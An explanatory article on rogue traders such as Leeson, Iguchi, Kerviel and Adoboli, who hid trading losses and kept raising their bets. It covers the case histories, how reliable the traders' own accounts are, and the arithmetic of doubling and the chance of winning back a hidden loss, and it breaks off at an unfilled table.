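# How traders who hide losses are drawn into ever larger bets

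## What happens when a trader hides a loss and bets to recover it?

Rogue trading occurs when a professional trader buys or sells securities, commodities or derivatives without the permission of the firm whose money is at risk. It has caused some of the largest trading losses on record, and several of them started small. Toshihide Iguchi, who traded American government bonds at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, lost $200,000 in 1984. The historian Richard Roberts writes in *Old Money* that Iguchi hid the loss, hoping to win the money back, and kept trading. By the time he confessed in 1995, he had lost about $1.1 billion.

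Suppose a trader holds £10 million of a stock-market index for a bank, and the index falls by 2 per cent. The trader has lost £200,000. This first step happens to honest traders all the time.

In the second step, the trader hides the loss by entering a fictitious trade in the bank's computer that shows a gain of £200,000, so that the bank's records show no loss. There is now a hidden loss, L, that the employer does not know about.

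The third step is a larger bet. With £10 million at stake, the trader would break even only if the index climbed all the way back, but with £40 million at stake, a rise of half a per cent would be enough. In general, the holding needed to recover a loss equals the loss divided by the percentage price move the trader is hoping for, so a smaller move requires a larger bet.

At the fourth step the market either rises or falls. If it rises by half a per cent, the trader sells, deletes the fictitious trade, and nobody finds out. If it falls by 2 per cent, the £40 million holding loses £800,000 and the hidden loss becomes £1 million. The trader is back at the second step with five times as much to hide, and would now need a holding of £200 million to win it back on a half-per-cent rise.

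### Positions, margin and paper losses

A position is a trader's holding in a market. It is long if it gains when the price rises and short if it gains when the price falls. Exposure is the amount of money a position gains or loses when the market moves by a given amount, and banks cap it. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, worked on a desk of eight people who shared an overnight exposure limit of €125 million. In January 2008 he alone held a secret long position of about €49 billion, nearly 400 times the limit. Every 1 per cent fall in the market cost the bank about €490 million.

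Futures contracts make positions of that size possible. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set date. The buyer doesn't pay the full price at the outset, only a deposit called margin. If the price then moves the wrong way, the exchange demands more cash, usually within a day. A trader who can't meet this demand, known as a margin call, loses the position.

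A loss on an open position is a paper loss, since the price may still recover. Closing the position turns it into a realised loss. Societe Generale's *Mission Green* (2008) describes how Kerviel used different methods to hide the two kinds of result. To hide open positions and their paper results, he entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset the real ones, then cancelled them before anyone sought confirmation. The bank's inspectors identified 947 of these trades. To hide realised results, he booked pairs of fictitious purchases and sales at false prices. On 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which added a loss of €22.7 million to the books and left no open position. He was hiding a profit that time, but the same entries with the prices swapped would hide a loss.

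A trader with a paper loss on futures has to find cash to meet margin calls. Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of the London merchant bank Barings, got it from head office. Just before the bank collapsed in February 1995, its funding of his unit was twice the capital of the whole group, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Iguchi, who traded bonds and had charge of the securities that his branch held in safekeeping, sold securities belonging to the bank and its customers. A trader therefore has to fund a loss as well as hide it. Loss capacity, K, is the largest loss the trader can hide and fund before being stopped.

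### Who counts as a rogue trader

Firms usually limit both how large a trader's bets may be (the risk limit) and how much the trader may lose before the firm steps in (the loss limit). In *Accounting for Greed*, Krawiec (2000) counts traders as rogue if they exceed the risk limit or conceal losing trades to get around the loss limit. Leeson did both. According to Krawiec, Iguchi made only low-risk trades in Treasury securities and harmed his employer by hiding his losses for nearly eleven years.

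The label also covers people with no loss to win back. Krawiec includes Paul Mozer of Salomon Brothers, who submitted false bids at government bond auctions in his customers' names. According to Roberts, Joseph Jett of Kidder Peabody was the first financier to be widely given the label. The firm dismissed him in 1994 over $350 million of phantom trades. A year later the governor of the Bank of England applied the term to Leeson, and it caught on in London.

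Four traders stand out among those who hid losses:

- Nick Leeson, Barings, 1995: £927 million, after the cost of closing every position, by the Reserve Bank of Australia's account.
- Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa Bank, 1995: about $1.1 billion, from the written confession that the Federal Reserve (1995) cited in its charges against the bank.
- Jérôme Kerviel, Societe Generale, 2008: €4.9 billion, the figure in Societe Generale's *10 Points to Better Understand the Jérôme Kerviel Affair* (2016).
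- Kweku Adoboli, the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS, 2011: $2.3 billion, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator fined UBS for its lax controls.

### What concealment changes

When a trader reports a losing position, a supervisor can compare the loss with the limit and order a sale, however strongly the trader believes that the price will recover. If the trader hides the loss, the supervisor does not know to intervene, and only the trader, who has the most reason to continue, can decide to stop.

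Societe Generale maintains that it would have stopped Kerviel immediately had it known about his secret positions, which showed a paper loss of €2.5 billion in June 2007. The bank is an interested party, and a French appeal court in 2016 held Kerviel only partly responsible for the damage, as the Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, records. The bank's own inspectors also found that his managers tolerated smaller bets within the day and did not act on several warnings. Still, the bank did act on the positions it saw. In July 2005 a manager noticed an uncovered position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz and reprimanded him. In January 2008, when the bank discovered his €49 billion of positions, it sold everything within three days.

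Those two discoveries also show how concealment raises the price of being found out. In 2005 Kerviel received a verbal warning. After 2008 the French courts convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system, and the last two are offences of concealment. A trader who reports a loss on the day it happens may forfeit a bonus or a job. Once the trader has forged a record, discovery brings a further penalty, and winning the money back doesn't cancel it, since the forgery has still taken place. Recovery only makes it less likely that anyone will look. (The law doesn't always draw the line in the same place: a London jury acquitted Adoboli of false accounting, convicted him of fraud by abuse of position, and the judge sent him to prison for seven years.)

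People who had no part in the trades can also be drawn into hiding the losses. Daiwa's senior managers learned of Iguchi's losses on 24 July 1995. They then hid the losses from the American authorities for almost two months and ordered further transactions to conceal them, according to *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer, 1995), testimony to Congress by the head of the agency that insures American bank deposits. The regulators responded by ending Daiwa's banking business in the United States, citing both the losses and the managers' handling of them.

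Hiding a loss also takes continual work. Kerviel had to replace each fictitious trade with a new one before the old one fell due for checking. Roberts writes that Iguchi did not dare take a holiday. Helfer told Congress that improper activities usually require the person responsible to be constantly present to alter records and head off questions, which is why American supervisors had long urged banks to make staff take two consecutive weeks away from their duties.

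### Escalation, loss chasing and gambling for resurrection

Writers use several terms to explain why the trader makes the larger bet. The terms refer to different things but are often used loosely.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because you have already invested in it or are responsible for it. In the standard demonstration, an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, people gave more money to a losing division of a company if they had made the original decision to fund it than if the experimenter told them that another executive had. The money at stake and the division's prospects were the same in both cases. Krawiec applies the idea mainly to managers, such as those at Barings who had recruited and trained Leeson and who kept meeting his requests for cash.

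Loss chasing means betting more, or for longer, after a loss in order to win it back. An observer could spot this pattern of behaviour in a list of bets without knowing the reasons behind them. A gambler with no employer and nothing to hide can chase losses. Escalation may well be behind the pattern. Krawiec illustrates escalation with a blackjack player who is $200 down and has to decide whether to keep betting in the hope of breaking even.

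Gambling for resurrection means taking a large risk because success would save one's position and failure would make it little worse. For example, a trader hiding a loss of £1 million might expect dismissal and prosecution if the bank finds out, and much the same if the loss reaches £2 million. Suppose this trader can make a bet with a 40 per cent chance of winning £1 million and a 60 per cent chance of losing another £1 million. On average the bet costs the bank £200,000, but it gives the trader a 40 per cent chance of escape with little more to lose. This incentive could lead even someone who felt no attachment to the original trade, and who knew the exact odds, to take the bet.

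Escalation and gambling for resurrection can produce identical trades, so trading records will rarely distinguish them. They differ in what would make the trader stop. A credible promise that nobody will punish a confession removes most of the reason to gamble for resurrection. It does much less to stop a trader who is escalating, because that trader still wants the original decision to prove right. In practice, the two motives may be hard to separate even in one person. Krawiec points out that traders value their standing among colleagues, and that admitting a loss damages it. A trader who takes on more risk to erase the loss may therefore be acting rationally if the goal is to protect that standing, but not if it is to have the most money.

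Not every ruinous secret bet is an attempt to recover a loss. Kerviel's fits that description only in part. He was €2.5 billion down in June 2007, but by the end of that year he had a hidden profit of €1.4 billion. He was ahead when he built the position, in the first weeks of 2008, that nearly destroyed the bank.

### Cases that failed

Leeson, Iguchi, Kerviel and Adoboli are famous because their losses came to light. A trader who hides a loss, wins it back and deletes the false entry leaves no loss for investigators to find. So we can't tell from the well-known cases how often traders win back the losses they hide.

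The number of known scandals doesn't show how often traders recover hidden losses. Let the recovery probability, q, be the chance that further betting brings the hidden loss back to zero before the trader's loss capacity runs out. If 1,000 traders hide losses and q is 90 per cent, 100 of them fail. The same number fail if only 125 traders hide losses and q is 20 per cent, so the public would see 100 scandals in either case. Societe Generale says that Kerviel was the only one of its 2,000 traders to commit fraud on such a scale, but the bank can count only the frauds it has found.

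Some direct evidence shows that traders can win back hidden losses. Kerviel turned a hidden loss of €2.5 billion into a profit within about six months, and his bank says it knew of neither at the time. In early February 1995, Leeson briefly won back everything he had lost since New Year, but not the £200 million or more he had hidden before then. By 27 February his total loss was £827 million, before the cost of closing his positions. These recoveries are known only because both men went on to lose far more.

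The famous cases are a skewed sample even of the failures, because small failures attract little notice. The dealers Roberts describes, whose small concealed deficits grew as they doubled up, got far enough to make the news. Many others may have gone no further than Kerviel had by the summer of 2005, when he was reprimanded over a position of €10 million.

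## How did small hidden losses grow, and what do the traders say about it?

After each of the four cases came to light, regulators, courts or the bank's own inspectors went back through the records, so we can follow in some detail how the losses grew. The traders have also given their own versions in confessions, court testimony, interviews and books. The records show how much a trader had at stake and when, but rarely why he went on betting, so for that we depend largely on what he says.

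### Nick Leeson at Barings

Barings Futures Singapore began trading on Singapore's futures exchange on 1 July 1992. Leeson ran both its trading and its accounts, because Barings expected him only to carry out orders for other parts of the group. On 3 July he opened account 88888, where he would hide his losses. In *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek trace what followed, drawing on a report by inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister.

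Account 88888 was officially an error account. Traders commonly keep one for small mistakes, such as buying when the client wanted to sell. They should close any position in it the same day and count the gain or loss in the day's results. According to Next Finance, Leeson claimed that he opened the account to correct an error by an inexperienced member of his team.

The Singapore inspectors' findings don't fit this story well. Leeson put 2,051 contracts through the account in July 1992 alone, and about five days after opening it he gave instructions that kept it out of the reports on his unit's trading. The inspectors concluded that he could never have meant it only for errors. A colleague's mistake may still have been among the first entries, but it can't explain so much trading or why he hid the account within a week.

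The hidden loss was about £2 million at the end of 1992 and about £23 million a year later. By the end of 1994 it was £208 million, as The Independent reported from the official British inquiry, and by 27 February 1995 it was £827 million. It grew about elevenfold in 1993, ninefold in 1994 and fourfold in the first eight weeks of 1995. In a statement to Parliament, the government put the loss at more than £20 million at the end of 1993 and more than £200 million a year later (Hansard, 1995).

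These year-end figures leave out large swings in between. TheJournal.ie puts the hidden loss at about £6 million at the end of September 1992. If that is right, Leeson had won back about £4 million by the end of December. Meanwhile, he reported a profit of about £10 million for the year, and Barings paid him a bonus of £150,000.

Brown and Steenbeek quote Nick Leeson's 1996 memoir, in which he describes trading harder and harder in the spring of 1993, "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off". In July the market rose, and his £6 million loss turned into a profit. He writes that he was so happy that night that he didn't think he would ever go through that kind of tension again. On the Monday morning he used the secret account again, and he says "it became an addiction".

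A trader who wanted only to get back to zero would have stopped that weekend. Brown and Steenbeek's account suggests one reason Leeson didn't. During 1993 he used the secret account, number 88888, mainly to produce profits for other Barings offices. He adjusted the prices of trades so that the offices gained and the account lost. If a contract cost 100 and he charged another office 98 for it, the office would appear to have made 2, the secret account would have lost 2, and Barings as a whole would have gained nothing.

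Part of the hidden loss was therefore the cost of the profits he reported. The loss would have kept growing even if his own bets had broken even. Those profits also made him a star within the firm, so closing the account in July 1993 would have meant explaining why his results had suddenly got worse.

Until October 1993 Leeson always recovered his losses eventually. After that he didn't, and his main problem became finding cash for margin calls. London sent some of it, and he raised more by selling options on the Nikkei 225, an index of leading Japanese shares. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell later at a fixed price, and the seller receives a payment at once. From January 1994 Leeson sold many options in pairs called straddles. In each pair, one option pays the buyer if the index rises and the other pays if it falls. The seller profits if the index barely moves but loses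 heavily if it moves far in either direction.

At the end of December 1994 this collection of options was worth about $178 million. In January an earthquake struck the Japanese city of Kobe, and mainly because of its effect on the market, the options showed a loss of about $108 million by the end of February.

Leeson also bought Nikkei futures as the index fell. By the end he held 49 per cent of the exchange's outstanding Nikkei contracts for March 1995 and 24 per cent of those for June. At the same time he bet that Japanese government bonds would fall, shorting more than 28,000 contracts. Brown and Steenbeek conclude from the market data and the record of his last weeks that he followed a doubling strategy. He had briefly recovered his losses for 1995 in early February, so he must have lost roughly £600 million over the next three weeks or so.

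According to his memoir, he also traded on this scale because he believed that his own trades could move the price in his favour. This is possible for someone who holds half of the outstanding contracts. But a position that large would also have been harder to get out of, since selling that many contracts would push the price down and add to the loss.

On 23 February 1995 Barings could not meet the exchange's margin call. The firm at first feared that Leeson had embezzled money and disappeared, according to *Collapse of Barings* by Singapore's National Library Board. Barings officials in Singapore found account 88888 on 24 February, and two days later the firm went into administration, the British procedure for insolvent companies. The Dutch group ING later bought it for £1, The Herald reported. Leeson had been due a £450,000 bonus for 1994.

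*Charting the psychological journey of the UBS ‘rogue’ trader* (Fraser, 2011) quotes a 2011 newspaper article in which Leeson described how the consequences of owning up had grown more serious over time. After one year, he wrote, he would have received "a slap on the wrist". After two he would have lost his job, and by the end of the third "it had become criminal".

The size of the losses makes this believable, but Leeson is probably too easy on himself about the first year. He had hidden the account from his employer almost from the day he opened it, so he would have had to confess to that as well as the loss. The account recovered its losses in July 1993, almost exactly a year after he opened it, and he could have stopped then without a loss to confess.

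### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa

Leeson's hidden loss ruined his employer in less than three years. Iguchi's loss grew for eleven years, from about $200,000 in 1984 to about $1.1 billion in 1995, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 2.2 every year.

Accounts of Iguchi's first loss differ, unsurprisingly, since he concealed it and outsiders learned of it only after eleven years. The difference has little effect on the estimated growth rate. If the first loss was $100,000, the total multiplied by about 2.3 a year, and if it was $400,000, by a little over 2. These rates are only averages, and the total may not have grown steadily. Leeson's loss also multiplied between the end of 1992 and the end of 1993, but in the middle of 1993 it had disappeared altogether.

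According to Roberts, Iguchi was hoping to win the money back. The American government bonds he traded are low-risk only in the sense that their prices usually move little. A trader who holds enough of them can still lose a fortune on a small move, which is how trades that Krawiec describes as low-risk could lose $1.1 billion.

Iguchi may have lasted four times as long as Leeson because of how he paid for his losses. Leeson needed London to keep sending cash, and each request gave somebody a reason to ask questions. Iguchi could sell securities already in his charge, so he could keep covering losses as long as there were securities left to sell and their owners didn't notice.

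It ended when he wrote to his employer and confessed. Nobody else had exposed him, and in this he differs from the other three.

### Kweku Adoboli at UBS

Adoboli joined UBS as a graduate trainee and began in the back office, where staff check and settle the traders' deals. He later became a trader on a desk that dealt in exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of assets that investors can buy and sell like a single share. In 2010 UBS paid him a salary of £110,000 and a bonus of £250,000.

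Prosecutors at his 2012 trial said the trouble began in October 2008. According to The Independent's *Bonus greed drove trader to lose £1.4bn*, they said he lost $400,000 on a single trade and covered it with a fictitious trade that showed a profit. According to the FSA, an independent investigation for the regulators found that he had consistently concealed trades from December 2008, though on a much smaller scale than in 2011.

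The evidence that the loss grew continuously from that $400,000 to the final $2.3 billion is weak, although the prosecution spoke of about two and a half years of gambling to make good snowballing losses. UBS (2011) stated within days of the arrest that the loss had arisen over the previous three months. Keith (2012), in *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, told Adoboli that his trading in the earlier period had caused the bank no provable loss, even though the jury had also convicted him of fraud for that period.

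For much of this time, Adoboli was hiding gains in what he called an "umbrella", a store of unreported profit that he used to smooth his results. The prosecution said it held tens of millions of pounds by May 2011. According to Risk.net's court report *Entire UBS ETF desk knew about Adoboli’s hidden profits, court hears*, a fellow trader, John Hughes, testified that everybody on the four-person desk knew about it.

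Meanwhile, the desk's reported results rose from $9 million in the whole of 2010 to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million by the second. The FSA found that its managers never asked how the desk had achieved this.

The large losses began in June 2011. Adoboli described them in an email to a UBS accountant, William Steward, on 14 September. He had been betting on a fall in share prices, and lost money when the Greek government won a confidence vote in June and markets rose. To make the money back, he switched to betting on a rise. He wrote that he then had "a couple of opportunities" to get out at negligible cost and did not move quickly enough. Share prices fell sharply in July and early August.

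HuffPost's *Kweku Adoboli* includes a passage of the email that is missing from The Independent's text. In it, Adoboli lists the bets still open in September, which were on a fall in German and American shares. He had changed direction at least twice in three months, so he can't have been clinging to one opinion about the market. His stated aim throughout was "to try and make the money back" before his contracts expired in September.

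*UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a summary by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, describes how UBS staff responded to several signs of what was happening. In June and July Adoboli broke his trading limits at least four times. Once he told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million, when the desk's limit was $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission.

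From June onwards, staff found differences between sets of records that sometimes exceeded $1 billion. In August Adoboli persuaded the bank's controllers that $1 billion of losses in the trading systems were booking errors. According to the FSA, he asked them that month to leave a total of $1.6 billion out of the reported results. On 24 August a committee discussed one of the discrepancies and decided that no money was at risk.

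Adoboli discovered on 11 August that the loss had already reached $2.3 billion, according to another Risk.net report, *Adoboli’s defence closes its case*. UBS eventually lost the same amount. If both figures are right, he kept betting for nearly five weeks, changed the direction of his bets, and ended with about the same loss.

Keith said that Adoboli had at one stage put the bank at risk of losing $11.8 billion, far more than it did lose, and that he took "larger and larger positions in a desperate attempt to recoup". Adoboli told the court that he had lost control in July and no longer appreciated how big the position was, the East London Advertiser reported. He had become "de-sensitised" to the size of the trades. He admitted lying to the bank's controllers to gain time.

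Steward had been asking about the accounts for four weeks. On 14 September he asked for the names of the parties on the other side of certain trades, which Adoboli couldn't supply because the trades were fictitious. Adoboli left the office, saying he had a doctor's appointment, and sent the email an hour later. In it he took full responsibility and wrote that he had misled his colleagues and his manager about the trades. Police arrested him early the next morning.

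He took much of this back at the trial. According to MyJoyOnline, he testified that he had "naively" accepted sole blame because he expected nothing worse than to lose his job and did not want to wreck other people's careers. BBC News' *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss* reports that he told the jury senior managers had known what he was doing and had encouraged him to take risks.

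### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

As far as his bank's inspectors could establish, Kerviel did not start out with a loss to hide. He made his first fictitious trades around July 2005, when he built the Allianz position that earned him a reprimand. By August 2006 he was hiding positions of about €140 million.

Early in 2007 he began to bet that German share prices would fall. Societe Generale's inspectors reconstructed how the position grew:

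- 24 January: about €850 million
- end of February: €2.6 billion
- end of March: €5.6 billion
- 30 June: €28 billion
- 19 July: more than €30 billion

The hidden bet had grown more than thirtyfold in less than six months. The trader's manager had resigned in January, and nobody replaced him for two and a half months.

Up to this point Kerviel looks like the trader in the simple story. At the end of June he had a paper loss of €2.5 billion, and he had been adding to the position for months. Then the market turned, and he closed the position in August. By then he was in profit, and on 21 August he made an entry that hid earnings of €343.5 million.

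He had no losses left to recover, but in September he began a new bet on falling prices. It reached €30 billion at the end of October, and he closed it in November and December. On New Year's Eve he had no hidden positions in share indices and a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built the €49 billion position, this time betting on a rise. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing it. The usual figure of €4.9 billion is the loss after subtracting the 2007 profit.

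Even after winning back the money he had lost, the trader had to hide his profit of €1.5 billion, because a gain that large would have exposed him as surely as a large loss. Earning it within his desk's overnight limit of €125 million would have taken a price rise of 1,200 per cent, so anyone who saw the profit would have known that he had broken the limit many times over.

Kerviel could let small amounts of profit from his unauthorised bets show in his results. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, of which €25 million supposedly came from trading on the bank's own account. The inspectors found that his legitimate trades could explain only about €3 million of that €25 million. The rest came from unauthorised bets, some hidden and some made within the day. These results supported his case for a bigger bonus. He received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of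 that, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*.

The hidden profit also led to his discovery. At the end of 2007 his books contained eight fictitious trades that helped hide it. Kerviel put an outside firm's name on them, and on 7 January the bank's risk department noticed that this firm appeared to owe the bank an implausibly large amount. Two days later Kerviel cancelled the trades and had his assistant make another false entry to hide the profit. Another department then found the same eight trades while calculating how much capital the bank needed. Kerviel's answers made little sense to the staff who questioned him, and on Saturday 19 January the bank arranged to call the firm that he now named as the other party. The call showed that the deal didn't exist.

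Kerviel admitted using fictitious trades to mask real ones. He insisted from the start that his superiors knew perfectly well about his excesses, but they denied it, Mediapart reports, citing an account of the criminal investigation. The bank's inspectors found that none of his superiors knew how he hid the positions or how large they were.

The inspectors suspected one other person, the assistant who handled Kerviel's paperwork. He had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a profit of €1,464,129,513, close to the inspectors' figure. They could not question him because the criminal investigation was still under way, and they left the courts to decide whether he had been an accomplice.

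### How typical are these four?

The table below adds Yasuo Hamanaka, who traded copper for the Japanese company Sumitomo, and John Rusnak, who traded currencies for Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks.

| Trader | Market | Concealment began | Came to light | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson, Barings | Japanese share and bond futures, options | July 1992; loss of about £2 million by year-end | February 1995 | £827 million, before the cost of closing positions |
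| Iguchi, Daiwa | American government bonds | 1984, loss of about $200,000 | July 1995 | about $1.1 billion |
| Adoboli, UBS | Share index futures | October 2008, loss of $400,000 | September 2011 | $2.3 billion |
| Kerviel, Société Générale | Share index futures | July 2005, position of about €10 million | January 2008 | €4.9 billion |
| Hamanaka, Sumitomo | Copper | mid-1980s | 1996 | $2.6 billion |
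| Rusnak, Allfirst | Currencies | 1997 | 2002 | $691 million |

Leeson, Adoboli and Kerviel each hid trades for more than two years, but nearly all the damage came at the end. Leeson lost about three-quarters of his total in roughly the last three weeks. Adoboli's loss built up over one summer, and Kerviel had a large profit three weeks before his bank discovered him.

These three also had chances to stop at little or no cost. Leeson had recovered all his losses in July 1993, and Kerviel had done so by August 2007 and was far ahead at the end of that year. Adoboli, by his own account, could have closed his bet on rising prices for a negligible loss. The wish to win back a loss can explain why a trader raises his bets while he is behind, but it can't by itself explain why Leeson and Kerviel began again when they were level or ahead.

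In *Prospect Theory predictions in the field*, Abdel-khalik (2014) gathered a larger collection of 60 cases, in which identifiable risk-takers cost their organisations more than $140 billion in total, and told the story of 14 of them. He was looking for real-life examples of prospect theory, which predicts that people facing a loss will accept more risk to escape it. He reports that almost all the people in his cases had doubled their bets, and that every one was a young man.

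These cases support the simple story less strongly than they seem to. Abdel-khalik himself says they are not systematic enough for the usual methods of archival research, and he chose them to illustrate the theory, so we would expect most of them to fit it. The average loss was $2.33 billion, well above Leeson's or Iguchi's, which suggests that the collection leans towards spectacular cases. The risk-takers were young men, but we can't learn much from that without knowing how many of the people in a position to make such bets were also young men. The collection shows that the pattern has occurred many times, but not what share of traders who hide losses go on to double their bets.

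### How far can we trust what the traders say?

These men have admitted to deceiving people who trusted them, and most of what they have said about it came after they were caught. Some of them also had something to gain from their accounts. Leeson has written a memoir and, with a psychologist, a book on coping with stress, and Business Post's *Nick Leeson* notes that he is paid to retell his story. Euromoney's *Lessons still not learnt, warns Nick Leeson* describes a seminar for the financial industry at which he compared his case with Rusnak's and warned that banks were still failing to catch rogue employees. Earning a living this way gives him a reason to present his case as typical and the bank's controls as hopeless. Adoboli also had a motive to shape his account, since he gave his evidence while facing a long prison sentence.

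At least one of Adoboli's two accounts, his email and his later testimony, is misleading about who knew. He wrote the email before his arrest and before he had any defence to prepare, which counts in its favour. But if his testimony is true, he was already shaping the story to protect his colleagues when he wrote it. If the email is true, he later tried to spread the blame.

Leeson, Iguchi and Adoboli all said that they were trying to win the money back. The records support Leeson's and Adoboli's accounts, showing that they took larger positions while they were losing. The judge at Adoboli's trial, who was scathing about him in other respects, also accepted this explanation.

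They also describe living in fear, although the records can't confirm this in the same way. Leeson said that at first he expected to be caught at any minute. He told Personnel Today that in the period before the collapse, "all I was doing was surviving". Adoboli told the court that the strain had affected his relationship with his girlfriend and led him to pray in a church. These descriptions are plausible, but they also invite sympathy. Leeson's version had been in print for sixteen years when Adoboli testified, so Adoboli's similar account isn't fully independent evidence.

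Nobody has shown that Kerviel or Adoboli was stealing. Societe Generale's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had diverted money to himself, and Keith accepted that Adoboli did not intend to lose UBS money. It is less clear how much they cared about their own pay. Prosecutors told the jury that Adoboli wanted a larger bonus. Keith thought that he mainly wanted to make profits for the bank, and that his bonus and promotion were secondary. Leeson said in 2011 that a trader in his position wants to make money for the bank, to be good at the job and to get a big bonus. He was probably right that these motives go together, since a trader who reports large profits gets all three.

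The accounts differ most over what the managers knew. Leeson accused Barings of incompetence and negligence. Adoboli and Kerviel went further and said that their superiors knew. A weaker version of their claim has some support. Adoboli's manager congratulated him on a profit from a position well over his limit, and Kerviel's former manager tolerated unauthorised bets within the day. But a manager can know that a trader breaks the rules without knowing that he has lost billions. Hughes's testimony about the hidden profits concerned the traders on the desk, not the managers above them. Managers at both banks also received a long series of false explanations, which would have been unnecessary if they had known everything.

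Brown and Steenbeek cite a suggestion by Kane and DeTrask that Barings' management may have known about Leeson's bets and let him enlarge them as the bank's only chance of avoiding disaster. If so, the managers were also gambling to recover a loss. But the official British inquiry blamed the collapse on one man's unauthorised trading and a failure of the most basic controls.

The traders' explanations are weakest for the times when they could have stopped. Adoboli said only that he did not move quickly enough. Leeson called it an addiction, which describes how compelled he felt but not what compelled him. He may have needed to keep up the profits he was reporting, or the recovery may have convinced him that doubling worked. He may also have come to enjoy the risk, in which case he would have kept betting even with no loss to win back.

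## What does doubling a losing bet do to the odds?

Adding to a losing bet makes a full recovery more likely, because a smaller price rise is then enough to erase the loss. This worked for Leeson in July 1993. But in the rare cases where it fails, the loss is much larger, and at fair odds this exactly offsets the higher chance of recovery.

### Averaging down

Suppose a trader buys 100 units of a share index at 20,000, and each unit gains or loses £1 for every point the index moves. The index falls to 19,000, so the trader is down £100,000 and needs a 1,000-point rise to break even. If the trader now buys another 100 units at 19,000, the average purchase price drops to 19,500 and a 500-point rise is enough. Traders call this averaging down. Each further point the index falls now costs the trader £200 instead of £100.

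The second purchase does not make a rise more likely. It is a new bet at 19,000, with the same prospects it would have for someone who had never owned the first 100 units.

If the index falls again, to 18,000, the loss reaches £300,000. To break even on another 500-point rise, the trader now needs 600 units and has to buy 400 more. At 17,000 the loss is £900,000 and the trader needs 1,800 units. In general, if the price falls by f each time and the trader wants to break even on a rise of r, each fall multiplies both the loss and the number of units needed by 1 + f/r, which is 3 in this example.

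### Ten tosses of a coin

A gambler betting on a fair coin at even money might stake £1, double the stake after each loss and stop at the first win. If the first win comes on the fourth toss, the gambler has lost £1, £2 and £4, a total of £7, and now wins £8. Whenever the win comes, the gambler ends up £1 ahead.

Suppose the gambler can afford ten tosses. The last stake is £512, and ten losses in a row cost £1,023 in total. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so the average result is

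(1,023/1,024 × £1) − (1/1,024 × £1,023) = 0.

If the gambler could afford an eleventh toss, the chance of losing every toss would halve to 1 in 2,048, but the loss would then be £2,047. The average result stays at zero however much the gambler can afford to bet. Doubling is certain to win only for someone with unlimited money and time.

### Why the record looks like skill

A gambler who goes through this ten-toss sequence once a week has about a 95 per cent chance of finishing the year with 52 wins and no losses. Anyone who saw only the weekly results would probably conclude that the gambler was very good. Brown and Steenbeek note that a doubler has a period of high and steady returns before the ruinous loss.

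*Double or Nothing* (Brown, Gallagher and colleagues, 2003) simulates a year of doubling in a rising but volatile market. It measures performance with the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure that divides the average return above that of a safe investment by how much the returns vary. In the simulation, 99.61 per cent of doublers got through the year without a loss large enough to have them fired. Their Sharpe ratio was 1.96, compared with 0.71 for simply holding the market in the same conditions. Including the doublers who failed lowered the ratio to 0.05.

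Selling options can produce the same kind of record. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a fund manager with no skill who wants to appear to beat the market by 10 per cent every year. Each year the manager sells options that will wipe out the fund if the market ends up on the wrong side of some price, and keeps the buyers' payments if it doesn't. The manager can choose options with no more than a 1 in 11 chance of wiping out the fund each year. By their theorem, the manager has at least a 39 per cent chance of keeping this up for ten years. They add that it makes little difference to investors whether such a manager is a fraud or has mistaken luck for talent.

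The published version of this work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Telling them apart also requires seeing what the manager holds, which a trader with a secret account hides.

Some real funds show signs of similar trading. Brown and colleagues examined the daily trades of 40 Australian share funds between 1995 and 2002. In six funds with strong records, they found a pattern of trading in individual shares that they couldn't distinguish from doubling, though it did not extend to the funds' total investment in shares. They collected their data from managers still in business, so a doubler who had already failed would probably be missing.

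Barings' managers thought Leeson was highly skilled. In 1994 the group that included his business made five times its planned profit. In February 1995, the month Barings collapsed, his boss in London called him a "turbo arbitrageur", meaning someone exceptionally good at profiting from small price differences between markets. Doubling explains only part of his reputation, because Leeson was inventing much of the profit. Only he could see the results of the doubling itself, and until October 1993 it had always worked in the end, so it may have misled him more than anyone else.

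### The chance of winning back a hidden loss

The same reasoning gives the recovery probability, q. Suppose a trader has a hidden loss L and keeps betting at fair odds until the loss is either zero or K, the most the trader can hide and fund. At fair odds, betting doesn't change the average result, so the average final loss must still be L. The final loss is zero with probability q and K with probability 1 − q. Therefore

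(1 − q) × K = L, which gives q = (K − L)/K.

In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist proves the equivalent result for a gambler trying to reach a fixed sum. At fair odds, the chance of reaching it is the gambler's present money divided by the target. For the trader, the present money corresponds to the remaining capacity, K − L, and the target corresponds to K.

The size of the bets doesn't appear in the formula. If the hidden loss is a quarter of capacity, the trader can stake the amount of the loss and, if that bet fails, stake double. Winning either bet recovers the loss, and the chance of doing so is 1/2 + 1/4, or 75 per cent. With a hidden loss of £208 million and stakes of £1 million at a time, the chance would be practically the same, but the trader would need about 129,000 bets on average to either recover the loss or run out of capacity.

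Leeson's hidden loss was just under £830 million when Barings collapsed, so £830 million is a natural guess for his capacity. The table also uses £350 million, roughly the capital on Barings' books at the end of 1994.

| Hidden loss | When Leeson had it | q if K is £830m | q if K is £350m |
|---|---|---|---|
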